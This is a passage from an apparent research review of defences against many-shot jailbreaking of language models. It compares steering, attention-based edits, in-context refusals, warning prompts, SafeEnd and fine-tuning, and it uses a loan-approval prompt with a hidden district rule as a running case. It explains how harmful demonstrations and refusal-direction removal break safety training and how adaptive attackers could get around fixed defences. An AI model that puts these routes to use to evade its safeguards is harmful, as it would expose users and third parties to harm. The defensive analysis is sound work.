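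The choice of tokens would matter a great deal. Suppose the 20 files contain 2,000 tokens, and the rule raises the score by 2 at each of the 20 decision words and nowhere else. The mean over all tokens rises by only 0.02, and the highest score in the prompt may come from an ordinary fluctuation. The mean over the decision words rises by 2, and averaging 20 scores cancels out most of the random variation. An attention-weighted probe could learn to give those words most of the weight.

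The early decisions would probably carry less signal, since one or two files are too few to show a pattern. Reading activations only at the end of the prompt is also risky, because a rule that depends on comparison may stay spread over the answers, as the rule about strings of letters seemed to do. A probe that worked on a rule about districts would need separate tests on rules about age, surname or employer, because probes did badly on unfamiliar datasets.

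### Steering towards refusal

A defender can also try to change the activations. Steering adds a fixed vector v to them:

h′ = h + λv,

where h is the original activation and λ sets the strength. In the usual form, the defender applies this at a chosen layer and at every token of the prompt and the reply. With the refusal direction as v, adding it makes the model refuse more often and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful requests.

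Steering can easily harm ordinary use because the same vector affects every input. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that strengthening one earlier steering method increased refusals but substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper's own method changes only selected components of the activation, chosen by comparing the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. It preserved MMLU scores on three of four models.

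In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) offer some evidence that many-shot prompts work differently from suppressing the refusal direction. If they worked the same way, adding that direction back would be an obvious defence. On Llama-3.2-1B, they removed the refusal direction at all positions and recorded the activations for ten harmful requests and the resulting replies. They then ran the same text without steering, preceded by 1 to 64 harmful demonstrations. The demonstrations began to overcome refusals at 32 to 64 examples, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as they added examples.

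The experiment is less informative than it sounds because a long run of demonstrations changes many features of the activations, such as topic and format, and all of them add to the distance. The component along the refusal direction could still have fallen without this being visible in the total distance. Some of the successes also look doubtful. In one sample with 64 demonstrations, the model responded to a hacking request by describing a programme to promote a secure network. Mishra and colleagues compared two ways to break a model's safety training and didn't test whether steering towards refusal could protect the model.

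### Steering tested against many-shot prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery did test steering as a defence against demonstrations, on Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't use the refusal direction. A many-shot prompt contains replies that the model never wrote, so they tried to help the model recognise whose text it was reading. They used three vectors:

- a "self-recognition" vector from their earlier work, linked to whether the model recognises text as its own
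- the difference between activations at the real user and assistant markers
- the difference between activations on text inside user turns and text inside assistant turns

They added these vectors to the tokens the model was writing, and also to the input tokens, which they call "coloring". They tried many layers and several ways of setting the strength. Every version either was too weak to reduce jailbreaks or disrupted the model's normal use of examples along with the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery give no figures for these attempts, so we can't tell how close the best version came to working.

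They suspected the model treated the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so they fine-tuned it with the vectors in place. Some vectors carried meaning, some were arbitrary, and some changed during training. None reliably did better than the same fine-tuning without vectors. In another attempt, the model learned to identify tokens coloured as the assistant's with perfect accuracy, but this didn't help it refuse at the end of a many-shot prompt.

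This negative result is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only one fairly small model and vectors about authorship. It doesn't rule out that a vector built from the difference between harmful and harmless sets of demonstrations could work.

### An edit that adapts while the model replies

Each layer of a model adds an update to the activation it receives. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scales that update instead of using a fixed direction. It does this at one layer, chosen separately for each model, and only at the most recent tokens.

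To decide how strongly to intervene, TERM measures how widely the model spreads its attention. It takes the last part of the prompt as a baseline and checks at each step of the reply whether attention has become more diffuse. These signals accumulate in a number C between 0 and 1, and TERM multiplies the update by

ω = 1 − βC, but never less than −1,

where β sets the sensitivity. At ω = 1 the layer works normally, at 0 its update disappears, and at −1 the update is reversed.

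Dang and colleagues compared TERM with seven other defences on seven kinds of jailbreak, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column covers harmless requests that look sensitive.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.1% | 5.6% |
| CAST, which steers only when an input meets a condition | 63.4% | 5.0% |
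| InferAligner, which uses vectors from a safer model | 71.9% | 19.5% |
| AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength to each input | 91.9% | 2.1% |
| TERM | 97.0% | 1.4% |

TERM seems to have done little harm to general use. Judges preferred its answers to the unprotected model's 50.5% of the time, and it kept 94.3% of the original generation speed. The more selective steering methods also caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than InferAligner, so how much steering harms general use depends a lot on when a defender applies it.

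The benefit varied widely between models. TERM raised the share of blocked attacks from 44.6% to 87.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.9% to 7.4%. The method depends on several parts. Without the baseline from the prompt, the Llama model refused 77.8% of the harmless requests, and without the accumulation over time it refused 83.4%.

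The seven attacks included role-play, coded requests and optimised suffixes, but none used sets of demonstrations. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks and attackers who know the defence to future work. Demonstrations could be difficult for TERM because it takes its baseline from the end of the prompt, which already contains harmful examples in a many-shot attack. If the model's attention looks much the same while it writes the next harmful reply, TERM may not intervene.

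### Can a local edit undo a task held at many positions?

One edit at the right token can change a short answer, but changing a long harmful reply would probably take repeated edits. TERM repeats its edit at every step, which partly addresses this. But it leaves the activations at the demonstrations intact, and the later layers can still use them.

Editing every position may not solve the problem either. Mishra and colleagues discuss a Bayesian account in which steering changes a model's prior, while demonstrations add evidence. They doubt that the two are equivalent inside the model, but the account is still useful for predicting behaviour. It implies that an attacker could offset a fixed amount of steering by adding demonstrations, just as with safety training that only lowers the prior.

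The defender could increase the edit's strength with the number of examples, but this would increasingly harm honest users who also rely on long prompts. This trade-off could explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found only edits that were too weak or too disruptive, although their own explanation, that the model treated the vectors as noise, is also plausible. TERM adjusts its strength, but it can at most reverse one layer's update, and it bases the adjustment on attention rather than on the amount of harmful evidence in the prompt.

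Steering towards refusal would help the loan applicant even less. If it worked perfectly, the model would decline to process the 21st file and someone at the bank would have to decide it, a result the defender could also get by blocking the prompt. Removing only the district's influence from a rule learned from demonstrations would be more useful, but no published experiment seems to have tried it.

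## Can the prompt or the training be changed so that harmful examples lose their force?

Openly harmful examples can be made much less effective. In published tests, a short warning around the prompt, or a single refusal added after the request, cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking to a few percent. Fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples worked about as well on a small model. Added text seems to help most when it comes right before the model's reply. However, nobody seems to have tested the warning or the added refusal against demonstrations written to defeat them. All these defences also appear to depend on the model recognising something harmful, and nothing in the loan files looks harmful.

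### Refusals at the start of the prompt

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed in-context defence, which uses demonstrations, as the attack does. It puts one or two examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request before the user's message. The table shows how often harmful demonstrations still succeeded against Vicuna-7B.

| Refusals placed first | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
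| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

The refusals nearly cancelled the effect of a single harmful example, but ten harmful examples still succeeded more than half the time. Two refusals had about the same effect as removing one of five harmful examples, or four of ten, based on interpolation between the columns. An attacker can make up for that by adding a few more harmful examples.

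Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the defence. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe speaker, with a small weight λ on the harmful one, and assume that each demonstration favours its own speaker by a factor of at least e^Δ. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the harmful speaker's, it is enough to have

k = (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

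harmful demonstrations. For refusals, 1 − λ replaces λ. Suppose λ is one in a million, ε is 1% and each demonstration doubles the odds. The formula then gives 28 harmful demonstrations or 8 refusals, and Wei and colleagues see this difference as a reason why a defender needs fewer examples than an attacker.

That comparison is misleading because the formula only covers prompts that contain one kind of demonstration. A model with such a small λ is already safe when nobody attacks it, so it needs no refusals. When a prompt contains both kinds, each harmful example doubles the odds of harmful behaviour and each refusal halves them. An attacker can therefore offset two refusals by adding two more harmful examples.

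The in-context defence also did much worse against attackers who took it into account. Two refusals in the prompt lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes developed on other models from 60% to 4% on Vicuna. When the attacker optimised the suffix with the refusals already in the prompt, the rate fell only from 95% to 75%. Wei and colleagues suggested that a defender could also put the refusals after the conversation, but they didn't test this.

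### The warning behind the drop from 61% to 2%

Anthropic tested the in-context defence on Claude 2.0 with much longer attacks. The researchers put the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions before the attacker's text. With 205 harmful examples, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. The researchers considered it impractical to keep adding refusals as attacks got longer.

A written warning did far better, lowering the attack's success rate to 2%. The researchers added a paragraph before the user's prompt saying that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that the model should consider the question's intent and feel free to refuse. After the prompt, they added a sentence reminding the model to answer only if doing so didn't conflict with its principles. The warning kept the rate low at every length tested, from 8 to 205 examples.

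In its announcement, Anthropic describes its more successful methods as "classification and modification of the prompt" and credits one of them with the drop from 61% to 2%. In the paper, the researchers got this result by adding only the warning, without first classifying the prompt, so it is not evidence about a classifier. A company could add the warning only to prompts that a classifier flags as suspicious, and the announcement may refer to such a system.

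It's also unclear which requests the 61% covers, though it is probably an average over all four categories of harm. The main text of the paper says deception, but an appendix describes 256 questions from every category. Elsewhere, the paper gives a success rate of 73% for deception with 205 examples and an average of about 59% over the four categories, which is closer to 61%.

The warning may have worked better than the refusals because of its position. The refusals came only at the start, up to 205 examples before the final question, while half of the warning came right after that question. Anthropic didn't test the two halves of the warning separately or try putting the refusals at the end.

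Other evidence suggests that instructions at the start become less effective in long prompts. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that when the context was short, a defensive system prompt protected a model about as well as changes to its activations did. As the researchers added padding, the prompt's protection weakened until the model did worse than with no defensive prompt. Changing the activations at every token kept working.

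Anthropic didn't measure how the warning affected ordinary use. A model warned before every question that somebody may be trying to trick it could start refusing harmless requests. The 2% result also doesn't establish that Anthropic's later models are protected, since attacks by He and Li succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How harmful examples move a request's activation

Chen and colleagues, who developed the one-demonstration defence, first measured how harmful examples affect a model's activations. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token. To compare these activations, they projected them onto the two directions along which ordinary harmful and harmless prompts varied most.

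In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations with one demonstration lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved steadily towards the harmless side as the number of demonstrations grew, and with 16 they were all on that side. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model stops representing the request as harmful and so stops refusing it.

The activations moved, but that alone probably doesn't determine whether the model complies. In a later test in the paper, Qwen2.5-7B complied with only 22% of requests after 32 demonstrations, although its activations had crossed over at 16. The paper also reports no comparison with harmless demonstrations. Any long list of questions and answers might move the activations away from those of short harmful prompts, so some of the drift could come from length or format.

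### Do examples act like fine-tuning steps?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing it with fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning on N harmful examples, the weights θ change to

θ′ = θ − α Σ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i and α sets the size of the step. The gradient shows how to change each weight to make the example's harmful answer more likely. Chen and colleagues propose that reading the examples has nearly the same effect on the request's activation Z as a small step of this kind, although the stored weights stay the same:

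Z with examples ≈ Z − (η/N) Σ J gᵢ.

Here J describes how the activation responds to small changes in the weights, and η sets the size of the implied step. The approximation is first-order because it ignores effects that grow with the square of the step size or faster. By analogy, an example of a refusal should push the activation back.

Chen and colleagues assume the most important part of the equivalence they claim. They define the activation after N examples as the one the model would have after a gradient step, and then expand that definition. Earlier work shows that a context's effect on part of a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can be written as a change in that part's weights. But that change need not match the one that training on the harmful answers would make, and Chen and colleagues don't compare the two directly. They acknowledge in their limitations that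 the account is an approximation.

The formula also doesn't predict the drift it is meant to explain. It divides by N, so it averages the examples' effects instead of adding them up. If all the examples have a similar effect, 16 of them move the activation no further than one does, unless η grows with N. But if η keeps growing, the step may become too large for a first-order approximation.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

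The defence, called SafeEnd, adds the same short exchange after every user's request: a one-line question about getting around security checks, and a refusal. The table compares its effect on many-shot jailbreaking of Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench with that of some alternatives. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-looking requests in the XSTest benchmark that the model refused, where the paper reports it.

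| Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.5% | 9.0% |
| In-context defence, ten refusals | 55.0% | |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0% | |
| One refusal in the middle | 42.5% | |
| One refusal at the end (SafeEnd) | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| MUSE, fine-tuning against multi-turn attacks | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The position of the refusals mattered far more than their number. Moving a single refusal from the start to the end lowered the success rate by almost 54 points. Using ten refusals in the in-context defence, which places them before the user's text, gave a rate only 3 points lower than using one at the start. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples have the most effect right before the request, which also suggests that models give extra weight to the latest examples.

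SafeEnd also kept the attack success rate at or below 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. If each example added a fixed amount of evidence, the attacker should have easily overcome a single refusal.

These results count against the paper's explanation of why the defence works. A first-order sum doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so a refusal with an unusually strong effect should also work at the start. Chen and colleagues also write that the refusal moves the activation of the request back towards the harmful side, but a later example can't change the activations at earlier tokens. The refusal can only affect the tokens that follow the request, including the reply. A simpler explanation is that the model has just read a refusal and continues in the same way.

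The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 78.1 to 77.8 on school maths problems and from 28.4 to 28.0 on a test of questions about several long documents. On a second set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% for Qwen. The added exchange took about 0.05 seconds to process.

None of those tests covers an honest user who supplies hundreds of sensitive examples. If a forum company asked a model to label an abusive post, a refusal would now come between the post and the model's answer. The model might refuse to label the post or might label it normally.

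### How far to trust the SafeEnd results

As with the perplexity filter, it's unclear how many harmful examples the paper used to get its main results. The rates with SafeEnd match the highest rates in the test of longer prompts, so the main results may show each model's worst case.

Chen and colleagues also tested SafeEnd against two attacks that approach a harmful request over several turns. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. With SafeEnd, they succeeded 0.0% of the time on all four models and both sets of requests. That is almost too good a result for one generic refusal, so other researchers should try to replicate it.

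After the addition, the last request in the prompt already has its reply, so the model has to go back to the user's unanswered request. The nearly unchanged scores on maths problems suggest that it usually does, but the paper doesn't explain how the model determines which request to answer.

The defence may also have benefited from resembling the attack. The request in the added exchange opens with the same three words as every harmful request in Chen and colleagues' many-shot prompts, so the refusal looks like the next item in the attacker's list. The refusal could be less effective after demonstrations in another style, although SafeEnd also stopped attacks that contained no such list.

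Many-shot prompts succeeded less often on stronger models even without SafeEnd. SafeEnd cut their success rate on HarmBench from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o, and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results give little evidence of how well SafeEnd would work on a stronger model that is highly vulnerable to harmful examples.

The biggest omission from the tests is an attacker who knows the defence. Some attacks adapt to the model's replies, but none accounts for the added exchange, and Chen and colleagues leave more adaptive attackers to future work. The exchange is the same for every user and the paper prints it in full, so an attacker could easily plan around it. Wei and colleagues' results with suffixes show how much protection can disappear when an attacker does so.

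### Anthropic's attempt to train the attack away

A defender who controls the model can train it on the attack instead of adding text to each prompt. Anthropic's researchers built training prompts with up to ten demonstrations, using every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers. The final question could be harmless or harmful, but the final answer was always harmless. They then tested the model with up to 30 demonstrations.

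As training went on, the model became less likely to give a harmful reply when the prompt contained no demonstrations. But adding demonstrations raised the likelihood of a harmful reply about as fast as before. In the power law, training increased C, the starting level, and hardly changed α, the rate at which examples take effect. This pattern held after more than a billion tokens of training.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones, gave the same result on a smaller Claude model, even when many-shot attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts.

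A higher starting level can still protect a model with a limited context window, since the attacker may run out of room for demonstrations. But Anthropic found that combining demonstrations with a second jailbreak can lower the starting level again, so a shorter prompt is enough.

The announcement says that fine-tuning only delayed the jailbreak and that harmful replies eventually appeared. But for this targeted training, the paper reports the probabilities of prepared harmful replies, with at most 30 demonstrations, rather than counts of successful attacks. Kim and colleagues found that such a probability can rise steadily while the attack keeps failing. An unchanged α shows that examples still influence the model, but not how many it would take to make the trained model comply.

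### A flatter curve after 4,000 examples

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. These included attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations, and a proper reply followed each attack. Some attacks showed an assistant answering harmful requests, and others showed it insulting users who had asked innocent questions. The rest of the training data was ordinary conversation and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

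A second defence, used alongside this training, strips role markers from the user's text. Half of the training attacks used invented labels for the two speakers, so the model was also trained on attempts to get around this defence.

The table shows the share of replies that were appropriate after 48 demonstrations (28 for the third set), averaged over two AI judges. The second and third sets of harmful requests came from sources that Ackerman and Panickssery hadn't used in training.

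| Test | Original model | Original, markers removed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, markers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Each defence alone nearly eliminated harmful answers to harmful requests. With the markers removed, the original model already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so fine-tuning made a clear difference only for insults.

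Ackerman and Panickssery also measured how quickly the harmful reply became more likely as they added demonstrations. The table gives the slope of the logarithm of that reply's negative log-likelihood per token. The slope appears to be per doubling of the number of demonstrations, judging by the values at the start and end of each line. A negative slope means that more demonstrations made the harmful reply more likely.

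| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Insults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, markers removed | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.011 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Fine-tuned, markers removed | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

After fine-tuning, three of the four slopes were slightly positive, so adding more harmful examples no longer helped the attacker in those cases. The slope stayed negative on the first set of harmful requests, even though that set came from the same source as the training data.

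Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slopes further by also training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies, intending to help it better distinguish the fake assistant from the real one. They abandoned the method because the model might have learned the harmful behaviour itself, although they found no sign of this in their tests.

### The projection to 256 examples

Because the slope on the first set is still negative, enough examples might jailbreak the fine-tuned model. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that this would begin at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. They assume that jailbreaks start when the negative log-likelihood per token falls to 1.0, where its logarithm is zero. The logarithm was 0.03 at 48 examples, so at a slope of −0.011 per doubling it would reach zero after 2.7 more doublings, at about 320 examples. Given rounding and the slope's error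 range, the number could be anywhere from about 180 to 710.

The assumed threshold adds much more uncertainty. It comes partly from the original model's results with four examples, when about 94% of its replies were appropriate, which is no worse than with no examples. With the markers removed, the original model had already passed the threshold at 48 examples, with a logarithm of −0.06, yet 99% of its replies were still appropriate. If jailbreaks began only at −0.06, the fine-tuned model would resist them until about 14,000 examples. The projection is therefore weak evidence of where the defence would fail.

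A direct test would have been possible. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues gave the same model prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so attacks with 256 examples would have fitted easily.

### What the fine-tuning cost

To check whether the model could still learn from examples, Ackerman and Panickssery showed it strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "even" and "odd". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from up to 64 examples. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original.

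This is good evidence that a defence against harmful examples need not damage in-context learning. But it comes from a single artificial task, and the training data included number-sequence puzzles specifically to protect this ability. Translation into an unfamiliar language or a long set of moderation examples would be a more realistic test.

After fine-tuning, the model also refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and it refused at least as many of 200 harmful ones as before. Its average score for ordinary conversation fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

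The only visible drawback of the fine-tuning was in long, harmless conversations. When the judges compared replies side by side, they preferred the original model's in 52 to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18 to 23%. When they looked at one reply at a time, they found both models' replies appropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference is mostly stylistic and that more varied training conversations would reduce it.

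### Why the two training studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their flatter curve to the training examples with invented labels. They write that the model doesn't generalise beyond its training set without those examples. This is plausible because varied labels make it harder for the model to learn a narrow rule about one format.

The length of the training attacks is another likely reason. Anthropic trained with up to ten demonstrations and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery used up to 48 in both training and testing. They showed that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but didn't test whether the curve stays flat beyond them. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's tests included the lengths used in training and the slope hardly changed.

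The starting models also differed. Meta had already trained Llama 3 models to behave safely after unsafe demonstrations, so 4,000 more examples may have strengthened a behavior the model had partly learned. Anthropic also found that larger models respond faster to examples, and Llama-3.1-8B is small. A fair comparison would apply both training sets to the same model.

Model size probably also explains why removing role markers worked so well here. Anthropic saw no such benefit. When its researchers replaced the speakers' labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", the activations at those words came to resemble those at the real user and assistant labels within a few exchanges. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model made less sense of new labels than a larger one would, and expect removing markers to help less on larger models.

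### Would any of this help with harmless-looking examples?

The in-context defence and SafeEnd remind the model to refuse harmful requests. A safety-trained model wouldn't normally refuse to process the 21st loan file, so the reminder would do little. Anthropic's warning is more general and asks the model to consider the intent behind the question, but the model would still have to notice the rule "decline Northgate" before it could object. A warning to ignore the applicant's district would be more useful, but only a defender who already suspected the rule would write it.

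The results on position could still be useful for the loan prompt. If the last examples influence the model most there too, a defender who has a set of fairly decided files should put them right before the 21st applicant. Nobody seems to have tested this on a jointly specified task.

Fine-tuning on insults comes closest to what the loan prompt would require. In the insult test, the user's last question was innocent and only the pattern of earlier replies was harmful. The fine-tuned model answered the question without continuing the pattern. But each insult was openly harmful on its own, and the training data included insults. The tests on unfamiliar data covered only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the model would resist a new kind of harmful pattern when the user's last question is innocent.

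The string test suggests that the fine-tuned model wouldn't resist the loan rule. Labelling digits "even" or "odd" and labelling districts "declined" or "approved" both require learning from examples which input goes with which answer. The model learned the digit rule as well as it did before fine-tuning, so the training didn't weaken pattern learning in general. The training seems to have taught the model to reject patterns it recognises as harmful, and little in the loan files is recognisably harmful.

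A developer may be able to train a model specifically against such rules. The developer could build many sets of borderline decisions that follow a rule about age, sex or surname, and train the model to judge the next applicant on income and debt instead. The developer would then have to test the model on a rule about an attribute left out of training, such as district. The test should also include legitimate sets in which the officer declines applicants with high debts, because a bank needs the model to follow that rule.
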